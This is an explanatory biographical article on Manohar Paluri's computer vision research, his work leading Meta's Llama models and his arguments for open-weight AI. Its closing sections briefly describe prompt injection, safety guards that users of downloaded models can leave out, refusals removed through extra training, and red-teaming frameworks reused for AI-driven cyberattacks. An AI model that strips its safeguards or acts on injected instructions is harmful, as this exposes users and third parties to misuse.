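# Manohar Paluri's career: computer vision, Meta's Llama models and Warp Sciences

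## Education and computer vision research, 2002–2020

Manohar Paluri is an Indian American AI researcher and executive who worked at Facebook, now Meta, from 2012 to 2026. He first worked on computer vision, the field of building software to recognise what images and video show, and later on Llama, Meta's family of large language models. He is now co-founder and chief technology officer of Warp Sciences, a drug discovery start-up (Ramesh, 2026, *Indian American AI executive leaves Meta to co-found drug discovery startup*).

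His work in both fields is based on neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. To set them, engineers run examples through the network, measure how far each output is from the right one, and use an algorithm to slightly adjust every weight to reduce the error. Pretraining is a first, large round of this on general data, before engineers adapt the network to a particular task.

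A language model is a neural network that engineers pretrain on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces sentences and answers by repeating this prediction. A model is open-weight if its developer lets other people download the weights, run the model and alter it, whether or not its licence and training data meet the definition of open source. Llama 3, the Llama generation most closely linked to Paluri, is an open-weight model.

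### From Hyderabad to Facebook

Paluri studied computer science at IIIT Hyderabad, the International Institute of Information Technology, from 2002 to 2006, with honours in computer vision. He worked there with several professors, including C. V. Jawahar, with whom he co-wrote a 2019 paper on tracing roads in overhead images. After graduating, he joined the Bangalore office of Sarnoff, an American research company, where he built prototypes in vision and robotics. In December 2008 he moved to the parent company's vision group. He has said that the researchers he met at Sarnoff were part of the reason he wanted to return to university.

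He began doctoral study in robotics at Georgia Tech in August 2009. He worked with the roboticist Frank Dellaert on simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a robot maps a place while working out its own position in it. He spent the summer of 2010 at IBM's Watson laboratory, working on software that flags anomalies in surveillance footage and on railways, and later built a navigation system for a mobile platform in a Boeing paint hangar. Georgia Tech awarded him a master's degree in May 2011. He continued his research there for another year, much of it with depth cameras, then interned at Google in Seattle, working on 3D maps, and started at Facebook in August 2012.

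Paluri holds a master's degree but seems not to have finished his doctorate, and no source credits him with one. According to an old Meta staff profile, he "was pursuing his PhD" before he came to Facebook. The biography in the announcement for his 2017 seminar at the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute says he joined Georgia Tech "to pursue" the degree but doesn't mention his receiving it. A biography written for a university seminar would be unlikely to leave out a doctorate. A computer science bibliography that includes doctoral theses lists none under his name, though it could have missed one.

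### The founding of FAIR

At Facebook, Paluri first worked with Lubomir Bourdev, a computer vision researcher, on an image classifier that Paluri has described as the largest in the world. He then worked on computer vision for products such as Graph Search and a redesigned News Feed. He spent some months visiting the company's offices in Europe and India before returning to its headquarters in Menlo Park, California, and joined the AI group in September 2013.

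That date matters because several biographies call him a co-founder of FAIR (Facebook AI Research), the group Facebook set up to advance AI through open research. The Carnegie Mellon announcement credits him with "helping co found" it. IIIT Hyderabad's *Computer Vision @ Facebook*, an announcement for another talk, uses the same phrase and is nearly identical, so the two count as one piece of evidence. A later alumni profile from IIIT Hyderabad lists him as "one of the co-founders", and Ramesh wrote in 2026 that he helped establish the group.

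Accounts that start from the company's side give other people the main roles. Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab* begins in 2013 with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, considering what Facebook would need over the next 10 or 20 years. According to The Next Web (2020), the two men decided to build a laboratory from scratch and picked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, to lead it. LeCun arrived in December 2013, according to Meta's *Yann LeCun*. The company evidently dates the group from about then, since it published *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) on 30 November 2023.

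Paluri was therefore in Facebook's AI group two or three months before LeCun arrived, and by December 2014 he was listing FAIR as his affiliation on papers. That makes him one of its first researchers, and "founding member" would be a fair description. "Co-founder" normally means someone who decided to create an organisation or set its course, and there is little evidence that Paluri did either. The biographies that use the word do not describe what he did in the founding, and his staff profile at Meta credits him with building the image and video understanding platform but does not mention a founding role.

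### Filters that span time

Manohar Paluri published at least 30 papers between 2010 and 2020. The earliest are about robots and depth cameras, while those from 2014 onward are about people, photographs and, above all, video. He wrote nearly all of them with others, and his place in the author lists varies. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work and the last is usually a senior researcher who guided it, but you can't tell from author order alone who had an idea or ran an experiment.

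Paluri is the last of five authors on a paper about C3D, a network for recognising what happens in a video. It builds on the convolutional network, the usual tool for images at the time. The basic part of a convolutional network is the filter, a small grid of weights, for example three pixels high and three wide. The computer lays the grid over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, then shifts the grid by a pixel and repeats this. The sums form a new picture, or channel, that is bright wherever the filter's pattern occurs, such as a vertical edge. Later layers run their own filters over these channels and so respond to larger and more complicated shapes.

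Such a filter is two-dimensional, which is a handicap with video. A single frame of a half-open door cannot show whether someone is opening or closing it. Running a two-dimensional filter over a stack of frames helps only to a limited extent, because the filter combines them into one image. This removes the time axis after the first layer, so the remaining layers cannot follow movement.

Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, used filters that cover three frames, three rows and three columns. If a filter's weights are high on the left in its first frame, in the middle in its second and on the right in its third, a bright spot moving right produces a large sum and a spot moving left produces a small one. The filter also slides along the time axis, so its output is another sequence of frames, in which the next layer can detect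 longer movements. Other groups had tried 3D filters, but Tran and colleagues trained a deeper network of them on far more video.

They first tested how many frames a filter should span. They trained networks with filters covering one, three, five or seven frames on UCF101, a collection of 13,320 short videos of 101 human actions. The one-frame network, which applied flat filters to each frame separately, performed clearly worst, and the three-frame network performed best. Size cannot explain the gap, since the networks differed by less than 0.3% of their 17.5 million weights. The final network had eight layers of 3×3×3 filters, and they trained it on Sports-1M, which contains 1.1 million sports videos in 487 categories.

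To test whether C3D had learned something general, Tran and colleagues used the trained network, unchanged, to turn each UCF101 video into a list of 4,096 numbers, then trained a simple linear classifier on those lists. The classifier identified the right action in 82.3% of the videos, and in 85.2% when they combined three such networks. With the same kind of classifier, features from a network trained on still photographs reached 68.8%, and the best hand-designed motion features reached 76.2%. Methods that also used optical flow, a separate calculation of how each pixel moves between frames, reached 88%. C3D passed them only when combined with the hand-designed features, reaching 90.4%. C3D's strengths were its simplicity and its speed of 313 frames a second on one graphics chip. The researchers put the code and the trained network online.

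### Splitting the filter

Three years later, the value of 3D filters was again in doubt. A 152-layer network that processed single frames had come close to the best results on Sports-1M, which suggested that a single frame contains most of the information needed to recognize an action. In *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*, Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017) called this result "both surprising and frustrating". Paluri is the last of its six authors, directly after LeCun.

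Their answer was a network with the name R(2+1)D, which replaces every 3D filter by two steps. Flat filters, 3×3 pixels and one frame deep, first process each frame. Filters of a single pixel and three frames deep then combine the results over time. How large the new network is depends on the number of channels between the two steps, M, and Tran and colleagues chose M so that the number of weights stays the same:

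M = t·d²·N₁·N₂ / (d²·N₁ + t·N₂), rounded down

Here t is the number of frames a filter spans, d is its height and width in pixels, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of input and output channels. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3×3 filters, the full 3D layer has 27 × 64 × 64 = 110,592 weights. The formula gives 110,592 / (576 + 192) = 144 channels between the two steps. The flat step then has 9 × 64 × 144 = 82,944 weights and the temporal step has 3 × 144 × 64 = 27,648, for the same total of 110,592.

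The layer with the more restricted form did better, even though it had the same number of weights. The figures below show the share of validation videos for which an 18-layer network's top prediction was correct on Kinetics, a set of about 300,000 videos of 400 human actions.

| Type of filter | Weights | 8-frame clips | 16-frame clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, on single frames | 11.4 million | 59.4% | 60.5% |
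| 3D in the early layers, flat in the later ones | 12.7 million | 62.5% | 65.1% |
| Full 3D | 33.4 million | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Split, R(2+1)D | 33.3 million | 64.8% | 68.0% |

Part of the explanation is that the split network applies a non-linear rule after each step, setting negative values to zero. This gives it twice as many non-linear stages for the same number of weights, so it can represent more complicated functions. Without the rule between them, the flat and temporal steps would merge into one ordinary 3D filter, and the split network could not compute anything that a full one couldn't.

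Tran and colleagues also argue that the split form is easier to train, because R(2+1)D made fewer errors on its training videos as well as on new ones. The difference was largest in the deeper, 34-layer version. If the restriction had only kept the network from memorising its examples, training errors would probably have risen. Lower training error does not show how much of the gain comes from the extra non-linear stages and how much from treating space and time separately, since both would reduce it.

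R(2+1)D closely resembled Pseudo-3D, another group's design that also separated space from time. On Kinetics, the 34-layer version of R(2+1)D beat I3D, the leading network of the time, by 72.0% to 67.5% when both were trained from scratch on colour frames alone. But when both networks also used optical flow and were pretrained on other data, I3D scored slightly higher, 75.7% to 75.4%.

### Labels from hashtags

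Besides better filters, more training data could also raise accuracy. Researchers usually pretrained vision networks on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.28 million hand-labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Labelling a thousand times as many by hand was not feasible, but Facebook owned Instagram, where users' hashtags, such as #brownbear, could serve as free labels. Training on noisy labels like these is called weak supervision. Paluri had co-authored a paper on predicting hashtags in 2015, and he was later the fifth of eight authors on the study that applied weak supervision at the largest scale up to that time.

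Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, collected up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images. They merged hashtags with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, but otherwise did little cleaning. They trained networks to predict the hashtags, then replaced the last layer with one for ImageNet's classes and trained further on ImageNet. A large network trained only on ImageNet classified 79.6% of test images correctly on its first guess, and making it larger hardly helped. The same design reached 84.2% after pretraining on 940 million of the Instagram images, whose roughly 1,500 hashtags the researchers had matched to ImageNet's classes. A version with 829 million weights, pretrained on the same 940 million images, reached 85.4%, the highest figure reported at the time.

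When Mahajan and colleagues replaced a tenth of the hashtags with random ones, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and when they replaced a quarter, it fell by only about two. The choice of hashtags mattered more than this noise. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, networks trained on the matched list of hashtags outperformed networks trained on twice as many images with a general list. Hashtags describe what is in a picture but not where it is, and the Instagram networks did worse than ordinary ones at locating body joints precisely, scoring 65.3% against 67.0%. The researchers acknowledge that other laboratories could not check the results because they had no way to obtain the same images. Repeating the work would also have required similar hardware, as training one network took about 22 days on 336 graphics processors.

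Hashtags have another weakness. A few are very common and most are rare, so a network trained on them sees many dogs but very few African dwarf kingfishers. In *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification* (2019), Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues, with Paluri fourth of five authors, tried to solve this problem. They trained a large network, the teacher, on labelled images and ran it over a huge unlabelled collection. For each class they kept the same number of top-scoring images, typically 16,000. Few photographs may be tagged as kingfishers, but a billion untagged ones probably include enough for a good teacher to find. They then trained a smaller network, the student, on this balanced set, and finally on the original hand-labelled images to correct the teacher's mistakes.

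The student in most of their experiments was ResNet-50, a common network with 25 million weights, small enough for everyday use. With ordinary training on ImageNet, it scored 76.4%. With a teacher that had also trained only on ImageNet, and about 90 million unlabelled pictures from Flickr, it reached 79.1%. The paper's headline figure is 81.2%, from a billion images that the abstract describes as unlabelled. The student never trained on the images' hashtags, but Yalniz and colleagues had used them to choose the images and to pretrain the teacher, so 79.1% is the better measure of what the method can do without hashtags.

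Much of the gain came from how the images were selected. The student scored 79.2% with eight million images selected by the teacher's ranking, but only 76.8% with eight million picked at random by hashtag, barely better than with no extra images. Yalniz and colleagues also tried the method on video, using R(2+1)D as the student and 65 million videos gathered by hashtag. It raised an 18-layer network's score on Kinetics from 69.3% with ordinary training to 76.7%.

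These records have since been surpassed. Weak supervision remained competitive for some years. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) tested hashtags again, on newer networks and a larger collection of images, and found them very competitive with other kinds of pretraining. It also warned that networks may learn harmful associations from the tags. Since then, transformers, the type of network also used in language models, have largely replaced convolutional networks as pretrained vision models. Developers pretrain them on images paired with whole sentences, or on images and video without labels.

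## From research manager to vice president for Llama, 2015–2024

Paluri also became a manager while co-writing these papers. Facebook had created a group called Applied Machine Learning to build AI for its products. The group's head, Joaquin Candela, told Fortune that the aim was an AI agent for every user. By April 2017, when Carnegie Mellon announced his seminar, Paluri was managing the group's computer vision team.

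The team's main product was Lumos, a platform that let other Facebook teams build image recognition models without expertise in the field. Paluri described it in a 2017 talk, which the investment firm LDV Capital published as *Facebook is building a visual cortex to better understand content and people*. Training a new network for each task took weeks, and running hundreds of separate networks over billions of images was not feasible. But the early layers of a network respond to general patterns and only the later ones are specific to its task, so many tasks can share the same early layers. Lumos let each team attach its own model at whichever layer best balanced accuracy against the amount of computation. The team could then deploy the model with one click to run on every new photo and video.

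Lumos had about 300 such models in 2017. Facebook's connectivity team wanted to know where people lived so that it could plan internet access, and it used Lumos to train a model to identify satellite images that contained a house. The team ran the model billions of times to map population density in countries such as Sri Lanka, Egypt and South Africa. Paluri told the audience that Lumos was "kind of born out of my internship", which would make him one of its originators. But the biographies for his university talks mention no internship at Facebook, and he did not say which parts of Lumos he had built.

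Paluri next led the applied computer vision and augmented reality teams, according to the biography that KAUST, a Saudi research university, published for his keynote on 29 November 2021. These teams supplied image and video recognition to hundreds of products across Meta's apps. GrokNet, a system from about this time, recognises products in photos for buyers and sellers on Facebook Marketplace, but it isn't clear whether Paluri's teams built it. *GrokNet* (2020) reports that the system matched exact products 2.1 times as accurately as Facebook's previous one, after training on seven datasets that included users' own tags.

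By the time of the keynote he had returned to research, where he led an organisation for perception and robotics. He later told IIIT Hyderabad that he had made sure his old institute was one of 12 universities in Ego4D, a research programme on first-person video.

He next worked on generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound. Meta formed a unit for it in February 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to The Information, the unit's leader, the former Apple executive Ahmad Al-Dahle, soon led 551 people, some of them from FAIR, and had six direct reports. The unit's work went beyond language models, as Meta was also developing an image generator, Emu, and a sound generator, Audiobox, which Meta (2024) presented in a podcast. An undated biography on Underline, a site for academic lectures, calls Paluri a senior director who led an organisation for generative AI.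 It also credits his team with image and video understanding for hundreds of products, so he seems to have kept some of his earlier responsibilities.

The sources disagree about when Paluri was promoted. Ramesh says he became director in 2015, senior director in 2021 and vice president in 2024. But Carnegie Mellon called him a "research lead" in 2017, LDV Capital called him a manager, and KAUST still called him a director at the end of November 2021. These accounts could all be compatible, since "research lead" may describe his job rather than his rank, and KAUST may have used an old biography or the promotion may have come in December. The 2024 date for his last promotion fits the other evidence better.

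### What leading Llama meant

In December 2024, Hays (2024) described Paluri as "a vice president of generative AI engineering" in *The debate over open versus closed AI models is ‘ridiculous’*. On stage at the conference she was covering, he spoke of the questions people ask "when you lead llama", according to a transcript of Fortune's interview. IIIT Hyderabad's profile also describes him as leading Meta's work on foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to particular uses), and "specifically the Llama models".

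Others were also described that way. Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, published in July 2024, says that Spisak, the head of product management for generative AI, "leads the team behind Llama". Fortune (2025) called Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, the face of the company's open approach to models such as Llama. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Zuckerberg pushed Meta to build Llama into all its products.

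No source names Paluri's manager. It was probably Al-Dahle, who ran the generative AI unit from the start and was still co-leading the unit responsible for Llama in May 2025, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Paluri's title suggests that he ran the engineering, while Spisak handled the product side.

Paluri's role appears to have begun after Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. The contributor appendix to the Llama 2 paper does not list him under science and engineering leadership, technical and management leadership, or core contributors.

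He does appear in the paper on the next generation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) lists him among more than 200 core contributors, meaning people who worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project. The list is alphabetical by first name and gives no roles, so it doesn't show what he did. Al-Dahle and Spisak are also on it, as is Dhruv Mahajan, the first author of the hashtag study.

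### How Meta made Llama 3

Llama 3 is a family of language models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released the two smaller models in April 2024, then the largest in July, along with updated versions of the other two. The design differs little from Llama 2's. Grattafiori and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better data and a much larger training run.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and a token averages 3.94 characters in English text. Meta trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which would be about 60 trillion characters if all the text were English.

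Most of this text came from the web. The team first removed sites with adult content or a lot of personal information, then duplicate pages and near-duplicate documents. They also deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This removed menus and cookie warnings but also some good text. They kept the rule because models trained on the filtered text performed better.

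Meta's researchers wrote a description of the quality they wanted and used Llama 2 to check whether sample documents met it. They then trained a much smaller, faster network on the results and used it to score the rest. About 50% of the tokens in the final mix were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% non-English text. A separate team prepared the data and had strong incentives to keep out questions from the tests Meta would later use to evaluate the model.

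The team next had to decide how large to make the model. For a fixed amount of computation, a bigger model has to train on fewer tokens. To find the best balance at different budgets, the team trained many small models, of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Extrapolating to their actual budget gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what they finally used.

The amount of computation follows from a standard estimate:

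operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to six. For Llama 3, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Grattafiori and colleagues report and almost 50 times the figure for the largest Llama 2 model. (They also mention "about 15T" tokens, but that is a rounded number and would give only 3.6 × 10²⁵.)

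Meta used up to 16,384 graphics processors at once, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the run would have taken about 67 days without a break, but the team counted 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period. About 78% of them were due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions automatically, and engineers had to do significant work on only three occasions.

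Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. To turn it into an assistant, the team trained it further on human preferences, in six rounds. In each round, people wrote prompts, compared answers from two versions of the model and marked how much better the preferred one was. They could also edit the preferred answer to improve it. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an answer and scores it accordingly.

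The latest version of Llama 3 then wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. The team trained the model on these selected answers and other examples, many also written by earlier versions of Llama 3. They had to clean this data because it contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies.

The last step of each round was direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. For each pair, it adjusts the parameters to reduce the following quantity:

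L = −log σ(β × [log(p(a) / p₀(a)) − log(p(b) / p₀(b))])

Here a is the answer people preferred and b is the one they rejected. p is the probability the model now gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this step. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its starting point. L falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

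Since only the difference matters, L can also fall when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The team therefore added a second term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer probable. They had tried more complex reinforcement learning methods, but found that direct preference optimisation needed less computation and performed better, especially at following instructions.

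### Attaching images and video

Work on Llama 3 also involved computer vision, Paluri's earlier field. In experiments alongside the text models, the team connected Llama 3 to networks that process images and video. Several people from Meta's vision research worked on the project, and no source credits Paluri with the design.

The first part is an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. It divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 square patches and produces 7,680 numbers for each. Meta had pretrained it to match 2.5 billion images to their captions. Encoders trained this way tend to lose information about exactly where things are, as the hashtag networks did. The team reduced this loss by also passing on the output of five earlier layers, which retain more detail about position.

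The second part, the image adapter, connects the encoder to the language model. In a language model, self-attention layers let each token draw information from the tokens before it, with more weight on the relevant ones. The adapter adds cross-attention layers, which let the text tokens draw information from the image patches. If the text is a question about the colour of a car, these layers can give more weight to the patches that show the car. The team put a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer, which added about 100 billion parameters to the largest model.

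They trained the adapter and the encoder on about six billion image-text pairs while keeping the language model's own parameters fixed, so the additions could not make the model worse at text-only tasks. This also let separate groups develop the vision and language parts at the same time.

For video, the model takes up to 64 frames, and the image encoder processes each one separately. Another component then merges every 32 consecutive frames into one, and further cross-attention layers pass the result to the language model. C3D and R(2+1)D instead combined neighbouring frames in every layer. A single frame still often revealed most of the answer, so the team told the people who wrote training questions to focus on ones that required more than one.

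Llama 3 has one documented link to Paluri's own research. Common subjects dominate image captions as they dominate hashtags, and the Llama 3 team corrected for this with a method they describe as similar to those in three earlier papers, including the hashtag study by Mahajan and colleagues. They kept every image whose caption contained a rare word or phrase. If all the phrases in a caption were common, each gave the image a √(T/f) chance of being kept, where f is how often the phrase occurs and T is the threshold for being rare. For example, a phrase 100 times as common as the threshold gave the image a one in ten chance. This shows that Llama 3 drew on work Paluri had shared in, but not that he introduced the method.

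Meta did not release the image and video versions with the text models in July 2024, because they were still under development.

### Llama 3's standing in 2024

The largest Llama 3 model performed close to the best models of its time. The percentages below are from Meta's own comparison, in July 2024, of the model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two generations of OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Test | Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
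|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU, with five examples) | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

Llama 3 beat the older GPT-4 and narrowly trailed GPT-4o on all four tests. It was furthest behind on graduate-level science, where Claude led by more than eight points. Unlike the other three, it was open-weight. Meta kept updating it, and Paluri counted five Llama launches in 2024, ending with Llama 3.3 in December. Newer models, including Meta's own, have long since overtaken it. As of July 2026, Meta's latest was Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*).

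## His public case for open AI models, 2024

Paluri began arguing publicly for open models after Meta had already committed to them. In February 2023 the company had offered the first Llama only to researchers who applied for access. It was cautious because an earlier language model, Galactica, had drawn so much criticism for invented citations and dangerous answers that Meta shut it down after three days. But the full Llama model leaked within weeks. Goldman reports that so many developers then asked for an open version that Meta's leaders held weekly calls about what to do next.

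Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who by then ran FAIR, wanted to release the weights of Llama 2. They expected openness to improve the model faster and at lower cost. Other executives asked how Meta would charge for a product it had given away, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used it for hacking. Zuckerberg consulted both sides and approved the release, and Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use on 18 July 2023. Goldman (2024) adds in *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model* that LeCun had also pushed for the commercial licence. Neither article describes Paluri as taking part in the decision.

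He defended the policy to Fortune on 18 April 2024, the day Meta released the two smaller Llama 3 models. He said competition from other open models made the company feel "supported and validated". He argued that the more models people built on top of each other, the faster they would find new uses. He also said working in the open would make models safer, but did not explain how. But Meta had not yet decided whether to release the largest Llama 3 model, and said this would depend on safety tests.

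### The case for customising

Paluri made his case at greater length on 10 December 2024, when Jason Del Rey of Fortune interviewed him on stage at the magazine's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco. The transcript that accompanies Fortune's video is machine-made and unreliable in places, with "by torch", for example, in place of PyTorch, Meta's free software for building neural networks.

He began by saying that for four or five decades people had overestimated what the latest models could do and had wanted to close them off. Each time, he said, they had failed to build a general AI that worked for everyone without customisation. He concluded that many people must be able to alter a model, and that it was "ridiculous" to imagine a world "where we enclose AI" and offer only an API, an interface through which customers send requests to a model on its developer's servers. As evidence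 he mentioned Llama 3.3, which developers had already adapted in several ways since Meta released it the previous Friday.

He also appears to have said that people had built more than 600 million variants of Llama. He probably meant downloads, which don't by themselves show that anyone has changed the model. Goldman had reported over 600 million downloads a few weeks earlier. In May 2025, AEI (2025), an American think tank, reported that Meta estimated the number of derivative models in the tens of thousands, which is still a lot of customising.

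Customers can also customise closed models by giving them instructions and documents or, with some developers, by paying for extra training, but they have more control when they have the weights. Goldman gives the example of a law firm that trains its own specialised model and owns the result. A Spotify engineer said at Meta's LlamaCon conference in April 2025 that an adapted Llama kept down costs and delays, according to Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025). These are good reasons for open models to exist, but they don't show that closed models will stop improving.

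Looking decades ahead, Paluri predicted that progress was "only going to happen if we actually go the open route". Two years later, AI has advanced very quickly, and the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which don't release those models' weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. The word "only" already looks wrong, although two years is too short to settle a forecast about decades, and closed laboratories also rely on open work, including published research and free software like PyTorch. It would have been safer to predict that openness would speed progress up or spread its benefits more widely.

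Openness also suited Meta's business, and Paluri acknowledged that the company was among those who benefit. Zuckerberg had written in July 2024 that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to their models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology. Meta AI, the assistant in the company's apps, runs on Llama, and Paluri said it had close to 600 million monthly users. Del Rey asked whether perhaps half of them had only come across it in search results rather than using it deliberately. Paluri replied that it was hard to separate the two kinds of use.

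### The question about China's military

Del Rey also asked why the world should trust Meta's approach when researchers linked to China's military had built on an early version of Llama. Reuters had first reported this on 1 November. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence, and hoped to extend it to command decisions. In another paper, two researchers at a state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

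Pomfret and Pang say ChatBIT was based on Llama 2, but they give its release date as February 2023, which is when the first Llama came out. The first Llama also had a 13-billion-parameter version. The difference matters for judging Meta's policy because Meta chose to publish Llama 2, whereas the first Llama leaked.

It isn't clear how useful ChatBIT was. Its makers reported that it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not define performance or say whether anyone was using ChatBIT. Pineau pointed out that they had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in an ordinary training run. This is a weak defence because Llama had already been pretrained, and adapting a finished model takes far less data than making one, which is also why open weights are so useful to legitimate developers.

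Meta also replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Its terms banned military use, but Pomfret and Pang, as well as RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, observe that the company has few ways to enforce them on a model that anyone can download. Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to American national security work. Fortune (2024) noted that this also conflicted with the licence's ban on military use.

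Paluri answered that competition in AI was worldwide and that the best models needed talent, computing power, data and distribution. He did not discuss ChatBIT. On stage he explained "distribution" as "aligning these models for various applications", but Hays took it to mean that Llama was easy to obtain.

He did not explain what this list had to do with China. He may have meant that a country with its own talent, computing power and data would make progress whatever Meta did. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, had told Reuters that he saw no way of shutting China out. But the list also supports the opposite conclusion, that Meta's releases can make a difference to China's progress. Anyone who downloads the largest Llama 3 model gets the results of Meta's talent, data and computing power for free, and has to supply only the fourth ingredient, fitting the model to a purpose.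 This considerably helps a military laboratory that is short of computing power.

### Weights and source code

On safety, Paluri compared open AI models to operating systems, saying that the safest operating systems are the open ones. He said that thousands of people "red-team" an open model, or deliberately attack it to find its faults, and others build safer versions for particular uses, which together is more than any single company could do.

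With open-source software, anyone can read the code, find a flaw and write a correction, which users then install. In November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the best-known open operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The number is evidence of how fast an open project can fix flaws, but also of how many its readers had missed. It doesn't prove that Linux is safer than closed systems, and Horne said that large technology companies were also fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update.

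Language models are harder to repair in this way. Researchers can interpret only small parts of what the weights do, so nobody can read through them to find the cause of a dangerous answer. Outsiders can still find such answers by testing, which is valuable, and Meta can then train a better version, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

Old copies of Linux also stay in circulation, but computer owners normally want to install security patches because unpatched flaws put them at risk. Someone using a language model to write malware has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses, and can often remove a model's refusals with a little extra training. Paluri's comparison therefore works for accidental faults, which users want to fix, but not for deliberate misuse.

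### Input and output guards

Del Rey asked whether Paluri meant that there would always be some bad uses and that people would build guardrails around them. Paluri replied that if your router breaks, you complain to its manufacturer, not to Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel. He said checks on AI likewise belong in the applications people build on a model. He thought it impossible to compress "all of the policies of the world into one model" because rules differ between regions and cultures.

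Meta responded by adding input and output guards around the model. An input guard is a separate filter, usually a smaller neural network, that checks the user's request before it reaches the model. If the request breaks the application's rules, the application refuses it. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and an output guard checks it before the user sees it. A pharmacist's application could then allow a question about lethal doses that a homework application would block, even though both used the same model.

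Meta continued developing these filters and in April 2025 released Llama Guard 4, which covers both text and images and which developers can customise (Meta, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Unveils New Advances in AI Security and Privacy Protection* lists violence, self-harm and child sexual abuse material among the things Llama Guard 4 is meant to block. Meta also released LlamaFirewall at the same time, which coordinates several guards and looks for other dangers, such as insecure code and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a document or web page.

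Guards are a sensible way to handle legitimate differences between applications, but they protect people only if whoever runs the model keeps them on. The developer of a closed model runs the guards on its own servers, where customers can't remove them, whereas anyone who downloads Llama can leave them out. The router comparison has the same gap, because it depends on a manufacturer having customers who can complain. ChatBIT's makers were building a tool for their own side, and the people it might harm were not its customers.

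Hays wrote that Paluri "did not address the safety issue when asked about it". That is too harsh, as he talked about red-teaming, guards and responsibility, but he passed up two chances to say what Meta could do about a user who intends harm. According to the headline of the same article, he called the debate over open and closed models "ridiculous". He was actually describing the idea of closing AI off, and he told Del Rey that a year earlier the question of openness "wasn't super clear to us", which suggests that he thought it worth debating.

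### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

By late 2026 criminals were using open models. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks, originally designed for red-teaming, let AI agents carry out attacks. Paluri had counted on widespread red-teaming to make models safer, but attackers can use the same tools to exploit the flaws they find.

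The resellers offer unauthorised API access to models, so attackers could also use closed ones. The NCSC's wording doesn't separate open models from closed ones, so the report doesn't concern open weights alone. The agency added that the attackers weren't exploiting new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

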